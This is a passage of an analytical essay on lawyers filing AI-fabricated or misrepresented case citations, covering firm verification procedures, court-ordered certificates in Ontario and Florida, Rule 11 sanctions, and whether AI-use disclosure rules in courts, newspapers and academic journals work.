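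This reply fits Gordon Rees less well. Judge Hawkins found that the firm had not acted in bad faith, and declined to use his inherent authority against it. But the bankruptcy courts' version of Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations whatever its intentions, and Gordon Rees had conceded that it was responsible. The firm avoided a reprimand, but Hawkins wrote that no "additional" sanctions were necessary, so he probably took into account the $55,721.20 it paid.

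The firms' conduct after the errors came to light also mattered. Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check every citation in 40 cases. In the 58 days between Goldberg Segalla learning about *Mack* and the July hearing, Judge Cushing found, nobody had read the other cases and reported what was wrong. He ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) cites the Oregon case *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* as an example of how a firm that is open with the court may avoid sanctions.

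Other judges have been harder on firms. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that publicly reprimanded a firm and its lawyer and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees. Rodriguez (2026) reviews Rule 11 decisions about AI and finds the judges' approach inconsistent and the sanctions ineffective as a deterrent. So the reply about bad faith explains the two rulings but doesn't resolve the worry about incentives. A firm that learns from these cases will certainly write a policy, but it has much less reason to check whether anyone follows it.

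### Procedures that courts have ordered

Some judges have told firms to change how they work. In *Fuller v. Hyde School*, a lawsuit over alleged abuse at a boarding school in Maine, the plaintiff's lawyer Kelly Guagenty filed a brief that mischaracterised cases and contained an improper quotation. On 5 May 2026, Judge Stacey Neumann ordered her to take a course on AI and to create "clear procedures" at her firm, Justice Law Collaborative, to prevent a repeat, but did not fine her (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026).

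Guagenty had already told the court in April that two more partners would review all filings in the case, that the firm had reinforced its rules on verifying citations, and that anyone who used AI in drafting would have to disclose it within the firm (The Maine Monitor, *Attorney for Maine client faces sanctions for AI-driven errors in court filing*). She said family pressures had kept her from doing her usual line-by-line check. Several people worked on each brief, and she could not say which of them had used AI.

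Her account suggests that the procedures should stop the check from depending on one person having time for it. When she didn't have time, the brief went out anyway. Having two more partners review the brief will help if they open the sources, but if they only read the brief, they may well find the same false citations plausible, as earlier experiments and cases suggest. The new disclosure policy should make it easier to trace an error to a tool, though it depends on people remembering and admitting what they did.

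Other orders ask for different things:

- In a Kansas patent case, which FindLaw identifies as *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, Judge Julie Robinson fined several lawyers in February 2026 and ordered one to file a certificate outlining his firm's procedures for future filings, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).
- In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, where lawyers had used the chatbot Grok, a Mississippi judge ordered an internal audit of every substantive filing in the case, as *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) records.
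- A California judge told a lawyer to circulate the ruling against him within his firm, according to Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026).
- Judge Hawkins gave Gordon Rees thirty days to send his opinion and its two current policies to every lawyer in the firm, collect an acknowledgement from each and certify that it had done so.

The acknowledgements supply what was missing from Preston's file, but they show only that a lawyer received the rule, not that she followed it. Circulating a ruling has the same weakness, because a lawyer who knows about the risk may still not check. Reeves knew about Butler Snow's policy, and Malaty had published an article warning lawyers to verify AI output. An audit finds errors that are already in the record. The Maine and Kansas orders come closest to governing how the next brief is checked, but the reports suggest that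 both judges left the lawyers to design the procedures.

### A check that leaves a record

A firm could go further and require a written record of the check before it files anything. Someone lists every citation in the final draft in a table, next to the statement it supports. A named checker, preferably not the person who drafted the passage, opens each source in an official database, marks the supporting words in a saved copy and enters the page. The firm files nothing until every row is complete. In the dispute over the eviction notice taped to a tenant's door, the table might look like this, with invented cases and names:

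| Statement in the draft | Source opened | Passage marked | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice was void when the landlord knew the tenant was in hospital. | *Marsh v. Oldham* | Page 412, the ruling | R. Osei, 3 March | Supported |
| A notice left at the door is void, however soon the tenant finds it. | *Marsh v. Oldham* | Page 413, where the court leaves this open | R. Osei, 3 March | Not supported. Rewrite or delete. |
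| A landlord must hand over the notice in person. | *Dunmore v. Castle Estates*: not found | None | R. Osei, 3 March | Not supported. Delete, or research again. |

The checker should write down what the court decided in *Marsh* before she reads the draft's version of it, so that she doesn't mark only the words that support the draft.

Such a table would have helped prevent several of the failures. Cranford would have needed a saved copy of each case that Reeves added, and could not have produced one for a case that did not exist. Mason could have seen from the table whether anybody had checked the 58 cases, without checking them all himself. He argued that nobody could plausibly expect him to read every case, but Judge Cushing held that he had signed without any reasonable inquiry, which would at least have meant reading the newly discovered case that supposedly favoured his side on the main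 dispute. A lead lawyer could use the table to find the few cases that matter most and read those.

If someone changes a statement or adds a citation after the check, the row goes back to incomplete. Otherwise a partner can add a string of cases at 2.45 on a Sunday morning, as Reeves did, and the table will still describe the earlier draft. The firm should also use a program to compare the table with the final document and find any citations without a row.

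Someone also has to be able to refuse to file a document whose citations haven't been checked. At Goldberg Segalla, that could have been Mason's assistant, who filed the documents. An assistant can see that a row is blank without knowing any law, but she needs written authority to refuse. If a partner can overrule her just before the deadline, the rule is optional. Lawyers can still file an emergency motion like Sullivan & Cromwell's on time if they delete the unchecked citation and any statement that depends on it.

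The time needed to check citations depends on the brief. Morgan Lewis's review of Butler Snow's filings covered more than 2,400 citations in 330 documents, or about seven per document. If each citation takes fifteen minutes to check, which is only a guess, an average filing needs less than two hours. A brief with 58 cases needs more than fourteen hours, a serious expense that clients may not want to pay. For comparison, the families' lawyer in the Chicago case spent 59.5 hours uncovering the errors and seeking sanctions for them.

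A checker can also fill in the table without reading anything. The saved, marked copy makes this harder, and a false entry has a name and date attached. But a tired lawyer can highlight a plausible paragraph in seconds, and an AI tool can do it faster. The record is therefore better evidence that someone opened the right source than that they understood it.

Artigliere, a retired judge, recommends that lawyers keep notes showing that they personally confirmed each source. He offers no figures to support this. None of the four firms told the court that it kept such notes, so their failures are a reason to try the practice but don't show that it works.

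Sullivan & Cromwell's correction provides some indirect support. The partner in charge learned of the errors on a Thursday evening, and by Saturday the firm had rechecked all its filings in the case and listed corrections to 42 paragraphs. The firm's lawyers could therefore find within two days what its ordinary review had missed. But they already knew there were errors to find, a large advantage over someone checking a routine brief.

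The Butler Snow audit gives little reason to expect dramatic results from mandatory checks. Morgan Lewis reviewed more than two years of filings and found no other invented citations, and no real sources cited for points they had nothing to do with. Most of those filings had gone out under the same loose practice that let Reeves's additions through. A recorded check would have found very little in them, so comparing a firm's court record before and after it introduced one would reveal almost nothing.

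A firm could use the tables to count how many rows fail the first check and to record whether the source was missing, misquoted or misrepresented. Every few months, it could take a random sample of completed rows, give the cited cases to a lawyer who has seen neither the table nor the brief's argument, and ask her what each case decided. If her answers often differ from the statements in the brief, the firm's checkers are finding the right cases but not reading them carefully enough.

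## Signed certificates and court sanctions

A firm normally keeps the record of its citation check in its own files, so a judge learns of it only after something has gone wrong. Some courts require an authenticity certificate beforehand, whether or not anyone used AI. This is a signed statement that every authority cited in a document is real. A judge can then find a breach by looking up a cited case and confirming that it doesn't exist. It matters much less whether a chatbot, a paralegal or the lawyer invented the case, which is useful because that is often hard to establish and easy to lie about.

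### What the signer promises

Ontario's civil courts have required a certificate in every factum, or written legal argument, since 1 December 2024. The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg 384/24)* (2024) explains that this includes factums from people without lawyers. Under the original Rule 4.06.1(2.1), the lawyer, or someone the lawyer had specifically authorised, certified that he or she "is satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited in the factum". The next paragraph of the rule presumes that a case is authentic if it appears on a court or government website, with a commercial publisher or on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. A lawyer could therefore comply by finding each case on CanLII without reading it.

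An amendment in force since 1 September 2026, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), also requires the signer to be satisfied that every quotation from an authority "accurately reproduces the text of the authority". The certificate still doesn't cover whether a case supports the sentence that cites it. For example, a lawyer could cite the hypothetical *Marsh v. Oldham* for a rule it doesn't support, such as that a notice left at the door is always void, and still honestly sign if she quoted the judge correctly.

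The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) changed Rule 2.515(d)(2) so that anyone who signs any court filing, including a person without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Florida requires no separate statement. The change was adopted on 28 May and took effect on 15 June. After giving the signer notice and a hearing, a court may impose a reprimand, contempt, costs, legal fees or other sanctions, strike the document, or dismiss the proceedings. The Supreme Court mainly wanted to replace a patchwork of local orders on AI with one statewide rule.

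An Ontario signer certifies that they are satisfied that the citations are genuine, and a careless lawyer may sincerely be satisfied when they are not. Florida requires the signer to certify the citations themselves. The Florida signer's promise that the document has "good grounds" is limited to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the promise about authorities has no such limit. Read literally, the Florida certificate is breached by an invented case even if the signer sincerely believed the case was real.

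The meaning of "accurately cited" is less certain. It presumably covers a case's name, volume and page, but neither the rule nor its commentary makes clear whether it also covers quotations or descriptions of what the court decided. If judges read the phrase narrowly, they will have to rely on the older promise of good grounds when a brief misrepresents a real case.

### Three Ontario filings without a certificate

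In May 2025 the Toronto lawyer Jisuh Lee argued a family and estate dispute, *Ko v. Li*, before Justice Myers. *AI Hallucinations Lawyers* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces Myers's first decision. Lee's factum linked to four cases. One link led to a dispute about commercial real estate, another to a wrongful-dismissal case and a third to an error page, and Myers could not find the three cases she had named in any database. The fourth case, *Johnson v. Lanka*, was real, but Lee had written that the court removed an estate trustee when it had refused to.

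Myers ordered Lee to show cause, or explain, why he should not hold her in contempt of court. She apologised, said her staff had prepared the factum partly with ChatGPT, and promised to take training. Myers first mentioned the factum's missing certificate in his second decision, which Sookman (2025) also reproduces. He wrote that by leaving it out, Lee may have "sidestepped the process designed specifically to avoid the issue". He ended the contempt proceeding on condition that she complete the training and not bill her client for the work.

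Her account of the staff was false. When the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers, pressed her for the names of those responsible, she admitted that she had written the factum with ChatGPT herself (Thiele, 2026, *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*). A tribunal suspended her for six months in July 2026. By then the contempt case had gone to Ontario's attorney general, and it was still open. Prosecutors call her failure to check the citations "indifference akin to recklessness" (Law Times, *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court*).

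*Ko v. Li* is a good argument for certificates. A judge who has to find out how an error arose relies on the account of the person who made it, and Justice Myers accepted an explanation that was untrue. If Lee had signed a certificate, Myers could have simply asked whether she had looked up the cases, regardless of who drafted the factum.

A signed certificate would have achieved less in *RSR Road Surface Recycling v Bonnechere Excavating et al* (Hooper, 2026), a dispute between two road contractors. The lawyer for one of them could not find a quotation that RSR's factum attributed to a real Court of Appeal decision. Justice Hooper called a recess so that RSR's lawyer could look for it, and meanwhile read another case the factum cited, *Louis Jones Construction v. Rocque*. Its findings did not match the principles in the factum. RSR's lawyer then admitted that he had used AI. He had confirmed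 that the cases existed but had not read them.

His factum had no certificate either, and Hooper found that he had left it out deliberately because he could not have vouched for the authorities. But if he had looked up every case, as he told her he had, he could probably have signed the 2024 certificate truthfully. The 2026 version would have been false because of the quotation, and neither version would have covered *Louis Jones*. Ontario also requires each citation to refer to the relevant paragraph, page or provision and to link to that passage where possible, and he had not supplied the links. This requirement might have helped more than the certificate, since a lawyer has to open an opinion to find the right paragraph.

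In March 2026, Myers faced a harder case, *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (Myers, 2026). He found false quotations in seven paragraphs of a factum, all attributed to real cases with correct citations. Again there was no certificate. The lawyer accepted that the passages were wrong but denied using AI, and said he had misread the cases. Myers could not see how misreading a case would produce a paragraph that isn't in it. He reasoned that the lawyer had either used AI and was hiding it or had made up the quotations himself. Myers had no power to examine computer records, so he referred the matter to the Law Society.

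Under the current rule, such a certificate makes a breach easier to prove. A judge could find it inaccurate by comparing the seven quotations with the cases, without deciding whether the signer forged them or trusted a chatbot. The judge would still need to decide that before setting a fair penalty, because forging quotations is far worse than trusting a chatbot's.

None of the three lawyers signed the statement, so we can't tell from their cases whether signing makes people check their sources. The cases do show that a factum can reach a judge without the statement. A court clerk could notice the omission without knowing any law and send the document back. Some lawyers would then check their sources, but others would take about ten seconds to add the missing sentence and sign it without checking.

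### Whether certificates add anything to Rule 11

American lawyers can object that a separate certificate about their citations seems redundant, because under Rule 11 their signature already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas listed eleven sets of errors in a brief about patents on website cursors. Only one involved a case that does not exist, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. The rest involved real cases, most with invented or misattributed quotations and others cited for points they do not support. Robinson held that all these kinds of error violate Rule 11, even if the lawyer meant no harm.

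| Error | Ontario, 2024 | Ontario, 2026 | Florida, 2026 | Rule 11 in *Lexos* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The quotation is not in the case | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| The case does not support the statement | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |

Both Ontario certificates are therefore narrower than the duty American lawyers already had. Ontario's original wording would have covered one of the eleven sets of errors in *Lexos*, or two if a real case cited with the wrong volume and court counts as inauthentic. Myers wrote in *Ko v. Li* that the Ontario rule "codifies part of the existing duties" of lawyers. A narrow certificate could do some harm if lawyers treat it as a complete list of what to check. RSR's lawyer had done almost exactly what the 2024 wording required.

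Supporters can reply that "every authority" is more precise than "reasonable inquiry", which is vague enough for a busy lawyer to believe he has made one. Myers explained that the rule's drafters wanted to remind lawyers to check because many did not yet understand AI's weaknesses. The reminder argument suits Ontario, where someone has to put the statement in the factum and sign it. Florida's promise attaches automatically to a signature the lawyer was going to provide anyway, so it may not remind anyone to check.

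Florida's version is more useful for enforcement. Robinson noted that federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge must show when she raises a Rule 11 violation herself. In Kansas, unreasonable conduct is enough. The appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith, and the one that covers California ordinarily reserves such sanctions for conduct close to contempt. A judge who raises the violation herself also cannot award legal fees under Rule 11. Florida's rule lets a judge act on her own initiative, lists fees among the sanctions and does not mention bad faith. It binds only Florida's state courts, but a federal rule with the same wording could make a real difference in New York and very little in Kansas.

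The objection is right about the lawyer's duty but weaker on enforcement. It is strongest for misrepresented sources, where Ontario's certificates add nothing and Florida's may add nothing either.

### Dividing the blame

A certificate names one person, but several people usually handle a brief. Five lawyers signed the two defective briefs in *Lexos*. Only Sandeep Seth had used ChatGPT, and one of his prompts told it to take "the role of a judge" and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting cases. That prompt, like the request for Wyoming cases in the hoverboard lawsuit, told the model what to conclude. Neither Kenneth Kula nor the lead lawyer, Christopher Joe, had read either brief, and Kula was abroad on holiday when they were filed. Michael Doell, the junior lawyer, had added exhibit numbers to one brief and suggested small typographical changes.

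The fifth was David Cooper, the local counsel. Lawyers from elsewhere need local counsel to file documents in the Kansas court, and Robinson wrote that his signature gives their filings a presumption of legitimacy. Cooper received the drafts the day they were due and read them through, but he checked no citations, because none looked wrong to him.

Robinson found all five in breach because none could delegate the duty to inquire, and then set penalties according to their roles. Law360 reports fines of $3,000 each for Joe and Kula, $1,000 for Cooper, and none for Doell, whose superiors had put him in what Robinson called an "untenable position". Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) gives the total as $12,000, which implies a $5,000 fine for Seth, matching the top of the range in Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026).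 Seth also had to report himself to the disciplinary authorities wherever he is licensed.

Five lawyers had signed, but none had checked the citations. The four besides Seth relied on him, though a reader who saw their names could easily have assumed that they had reviewed the briefs too. Robinson pointed out that lawyers who had not read the briefs could have avoided the risk by not signing. If firms followed that advice, courts could learn more from a signature, but fewer lawyers would have a personal reason to check citations.

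A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with local counsel in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Cooper was in much the same position and had also apologised. Both courts agree that a late draft does not excuse skipping the check, but they differ on whether local counsel should have to pay.

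Courts can also hold people responsible for filings they did not sign. In *Hill v. Workday*, Judge Peter Kang sanctioned Lenden Webb mainly for failing to supervise Katherine Cervantes, whom he had already admonished. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) quotes Kang's view that supervisors "who do not draft or sign submissions" but remain on the case must still question defective ones. Webb had to pay $1,001 and take four hours of training, half of it on supervision. The amount probably matters, because California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar.

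Courts can also sanction lawyers for briefs they hired someone else to write. *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* (Cook, 2026) describes an Alberta appeal in which a contractor, also a lawyer, had used AI to draft the brief. Nearly half the cases in its table of authorities did not exist. The lead lawyer argued that making him pay personally would have a "chilling effect on the profession". The court ordered him to pay C$17,550 of the other side's costs, partly because he had ignored a rule requiring a link to, or a copy of, every authority.

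### From a training course to a lost case

The mildest sanctions, such as the course and new procedures that Kelly Guagenty's judge ordered in Maine, involve no fine. Judges sometimes design sanctions to help others. In Pennsylvania, Judge Mark Kearney sanctioned two lawyers over at least eight invented citations. He ordered one to pay $4,000 to a legal-aid organisation and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

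Larger sums often reimburse the other side, like the $55,721.20 that Gordon Rees paid, so they reflect how much work the false citations caused as well as how bad the conduct was. Shahryar Mazaheri, an Ontario lawyer challenging the suspension of his licence, represented himself and used AI for several documents without checking them. A tribunal ordered him to pay C$31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*.

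For many lawyers, disqualification and referral to the bar, as in *Johnson v. Dunn*, are worse than paying any of these amounts. Lee's suspension was a heavy penalty for a lawyer who practised alone, though the tribunal was punishing repeated lies as well as false citations.

The sanctions in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York case, are among the most severe. The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes how a lawyer filed a motion with many false citations and Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain himself. His explanation contained another false citation and appeared to be AI-generated as well. A few days before the hearing, he submitted a reply brief with more false citations. In February 2026, Failla struck out his client's filings, ordered the lawyer to pay the opponents' fees and entered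 a default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on the merits.

A default judgment saves the opponents from paying for another round of checking, but it harms a client who may have had no way of knowing what the lawyer was doing. Even a milder response can hurt the client. In *Lexos*, Robinson struck out the defective brief and let the lawyers remove the false material, but refused to let them add better authorities or new arguments. Myers took more care to protect the client in *Ko v. Li*, where Lee could not charge for the factum.

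### Whether sanctions deter

Counts of recorded cases are weak evidence of whether sanctions deter false citations. Cases multiplied from 2023 to 2025 even as courts became harsher, but AI use and detection also grew, so the count could have risen even if sanctions prevented many false citations. The count fell during 2026, but better AI models would also lower it.

The ordinary penalty may also not have grown much. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and their firm paid $5,000 in 2023, and Seth paid $5,000 in 2026. Courts have imposed severe sanctions such as default judgment, but a lawyer who makes one mistake and admits it probably faces much the same fine as in 2023.

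A fine of that size is a weak financial incentive. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours and a lawyer values her time at $400 an hour. Skipping the check saves $800, so a $5,000 fine makes checking worthwhile only if the chance of being fined is above 16%. Publicity and discipline make the penalty considerably heavier. Myers believed that the press coverage of *Ko v. Li* had already deterred other lawyers and had affected Lee far more than a small fine would. Yet the factums in *RSR* and *Kapahi* were both before Ontario courts in November 2025, six months later. Two cases cannot show that the publicity had no effect, because lawyers who checked their citations after reading the news would go unnoticed.

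Threats also work only on people who are making a choice. Seth said he had intended to check the citations and either thought he had done so or was too distracted by the illnesses of his mother and aunt, both of whom died that summer. If that is true, a larger fine would have helped little, but a step that blocked the filing until someone had checked the citations would have helped much more.

Repeat offenders are a separate kind of evidence, because they were personally warned and cannot plead ignorance of the risk. Failla wrote that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* "was not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions". Cassie Preston filed further false citations after her opponents had reported the first ones. Dino (2026) reports in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* that the tribunal banned the lawyer for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted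 submissions. NWSidebar recounts that the false material in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* ran through three briefs over five months, but the lawyers wrote at least some of those briefs before anyone objected, so the case is weaker evidence about the effect of warnings.

These lawyers show that a warning can fail, but not how often. Preston and the *Flycatcher* lawyer reoffended before any court had punished them over those filings, so their conduct is evidence only about the threat of a penalty. A better test would check a sample of filings from the following year for every lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2025. Comparing lawyers who paid fines with those who received only warnings would be harder, because judges fine the worse offenders.

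Suspending a lawyer who keeps filing false citations stops him from filing briefs for clients, whether or not sanctions deter him. He may still file documents in his own case, as Mazaheri did.

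## Rules that require writers to disclose AI use

A disclosure rule requires writers to state whether, and sometimes how, they used AI. Unlike a certificate, it covers the use of the tool rather than the sources, but it could still reduce false sources. A disclosure could warn readers, who might then look up a citation they would otherwise have trusted. The duty to disclose could also prompt writers to think about what the AI contributed and check it. Law clerks, editors and peer reviewers who can't check everything could use disclosures to find the riskiest documents. However, disclosures can warn readers and guide reviewers only if writers make them, and most writers don't.

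### The Federal Court of Canada's declaration

Canada's Federal Court first required declarations of AI use in December 2023. Its current rule, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires anyone who files a document with AI-generated content to declare this in the first paragraph, either for the whole document or for particular paragraphs. The duty applies when the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when the AI only suggests changes that a person then makes. The court promises that a declaration in itself "will not attract an adverse inference", so judges should not think less of a document because of it. The court also urges people to verify AI content, but doesn't require them to declare whether they did.

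Schmitz (2024) reports in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* that Justice Alan Diner explained the rule in a video. A lawyer who asks a generative AI for the leading cases must declare this, even after confirming the cases exist. Diner wanted the court and the other side to know about the AI use, and hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

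Hardly anyone complied with the requirement to declare AI use. Diner knew of two declarations by November 2024. In all of 2024, Chief Justice Paul Crampton counted "only three or four" in almost 28,000 filings, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If only 1% of those filings had needed a declaration, the court should have received about 280.

In October 2025, Crampton said that very few lawyers had declared AI use, though he gave no new count. He added that more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). Some of these lawyers may use it only for tasks that the rule exempts, such as checking grammar, so a show of hands can't give a compliance rate. But exempt uses are unlikely to explain such a large gap between use and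 disclosure.

The court has since begun to penalise failure to declare AI use. Its guidelines of June 2025, quoted in Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, warn of costs or contempt proceedings. That month, in the immigration case *Hussein v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2025) ordered a lawyer to pay C$100 personally. He had relied on nonexistent cases from the AI tool Visto.ai, and admitted using AI only after four directions from the court. Associate Judge Catharine Moore wrote that the "real issue" was his failure to declare the AI, rather than his use of it. She kept the amount low partly because he had not charged his clients and the government's side had ignored all four directions too. She wrote that the government's lawyers should have told the court if they had noticed the fake cases.

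In July 2025, in *Lloyd's Register v. Choi*, the Federal Court (2025) removed a motion from its file and ordered Munchang Choi, who represented himself, to pay C$500. Choi admitted using AI but had not declared it, although he had learned of that duty in an earlier case. *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing* (Singh, 2026) describes what may be the largest penalty, from March 2026. A national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer had to pay costs on a higher scale, meant to cover most of the other side's legal fees, for relying on invented cases.

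In both *Hussein* and *Choi*, the court asked about AI because a cited case did not exist. A lawyer who uses AI, declares nothing and cites only real cases is very unlikely to face that question, even if the cases don't support the argument. So far the rule has mainly added a penalty for people a court has already caught with a fabricated citation.

### American courts that turned against disclosure

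Judge Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, issued one of the first American disclosure orders in June 2023, within two weeks of the first news reports about *Mata v. Avianca*. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023) reproduces the text. Anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting had to name the tool and explain how they had used it. Fuentes added that he would still treat a signature under Rule 11 as a representation that the signer had read every cited authority and confirmed it existed. The order therefore gave him more information without requiring lawyers to do more checking. He withdrew it less than a year later because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

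*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* argues more broadly against court orders that require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they have checked its output. Judge Michael Baylson's order in Pennsylvania covers AI used "in any way", which might include Grammarly or the search box of a legal database. A detailed disclosure might also reveal a lawyer's strategy. Judge Brantley Starr's order in Texas requires lawyers to certify, when they first appear in a case, that a person will check any AI-drafted text against print reports or traditional databases. They may not have written a brief by then, so the certificate can't prompt them to check any particular citation.

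The article also predicted in 2023 that generative AI use would become almost universal, which would make disclosures much less useful for choosing what to check. If 200 of 1,000 briefs use AI and all the lawyers disclose it, a clerk can skip checking the other 800, but if 900 use it, the clerk can skip only 100.

The Illinois Supreme Court advises judges against requiring disclosure because it considers the existing rules of professional conduct sufficient. Its guidance isn't binding, and several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway, as Walter notes in the National Law Review. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. Walter argues that disclosure requirements of all kinds are failing, and cites more than 1,500 American cases of AI hallucination. But that total includes cases from courts that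 require disclosure and courts that don't, so it can't show whether the requirement makes a difference.

In Florida, several judicial circuits had required both disclosure and certification. The Supreme Court of Florida called those orders reasonable but objected that lawyers had different obligations in different parts of the state. It adopted a statewide rule that cited authorities must exist and be cited accurately, and it barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, though they may still warn people about the risks. The order cites no data on whether disclosure had worked, so the change is evidence about the burden and consistency of the requirements but not about their effectiveness.

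### Five disclosures in 100 newspaper articles

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that five disclosed the use of AI.

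Nine of the 100 newspapers had a public policy on AI. Seven allowed AI use with disclosure, and five of the seven articles from those papers complied. The other two papers, the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, ban AI-generated content. If Pangram's results were correct, four of the nine articles broke their own paper's policy. A later version of the study doubled the sample to 200 articles and found seven disclosures.

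All five disclosures in the first sample came from newspapers that require them, which is mildly encouraging. But they appeared only in environmental reporting, such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts. A publisher can add a standard notice to every automated forecast, as Oregon Live seems to do, without any reporter having to disclose their own AI use. Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters, chosen because Pangram had flagged several of their recent articles. The flagged share of their work rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to about 40% in 2025, and none of them disclosed using AI.

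Two of the study's authors developed Pangram. An outside test found that it wrongly flags 0.08% of human-written texts, which would mean about 150 false alarms among the roughly 17,000 flagged articles. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, a rival detector, GPTZero, classed 108 as human-written. That disagreement has little effect on the overall disclosure rate, but it is a good reason not to accuse a particular newspaper based on one article.

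### Disclosure in journals and at conferences

Academics disclose AI use even less often, at least in journals. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy. He and Bu estimated the amount of AI-written text from changes in word frequencies and found that it grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

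That headline result isn't a fair test of disclosure rules, which don't aim to reduce the use of AI. The figures on disclosure are more relevant. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 for which He and Bu had the full text, only 76 disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when the estimated level of AI use was still about 40 times as high. About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of the journals had one, so there is no sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose.

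The count of 76 is probably too low. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals ask for the declaration in a separate section just before the references. Some of the policies may also have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

Disclosure rates are much higher at two computer-science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports disclosures in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of the 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them disclose it in the paper or in a checklist they completed at submission. Asking every author directly probably works much better than posting a policy on a website, although computer scientists are also more open about AI than many other researchers.

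Almost all the ICLR disclosures (96.5%) mention editing the text, but only 23% state that the authors take responsibility for the work. At EMNLP, only 2% do. One ICLR statement, which accepts full responsibility and describes the AI's role in three paragraphs, appears word for word in 95 submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and Pangram classed the statement as AI-generated. The duty to disclose probably prompted little reflection in authors who copied their account of AI use from someone else.

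Writers may follow a disclosure policy honestly and still leave out the uses of AI most likely to introduce a false reference. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks. Finding relevant literature and formatting references were both among the five tasks for which disclosure was rated least necessary, and the model policy based on these answers makes disclosing them optional. Yet when Latham & Watkins asked Claude to format a citation, Claude replaced the article's title and authors with incorrect ones.

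### Why writers stay silent

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know the rules or aren't sure whether their use of AI counts, and that others fear for their reputation. The rules are often unclear. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that none of the four main computer-science societies specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

Writers' fear that disclosure will harm their reputation also has some basis. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, summarised in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, apparently because others saw their work as less legitimate. In one study reviewed in *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers rated identical texts much lower when the label named AI as the author. In another, the label did not change how much readers trusted the text's quality, but they thought the writer was less qualified and less hard-working.

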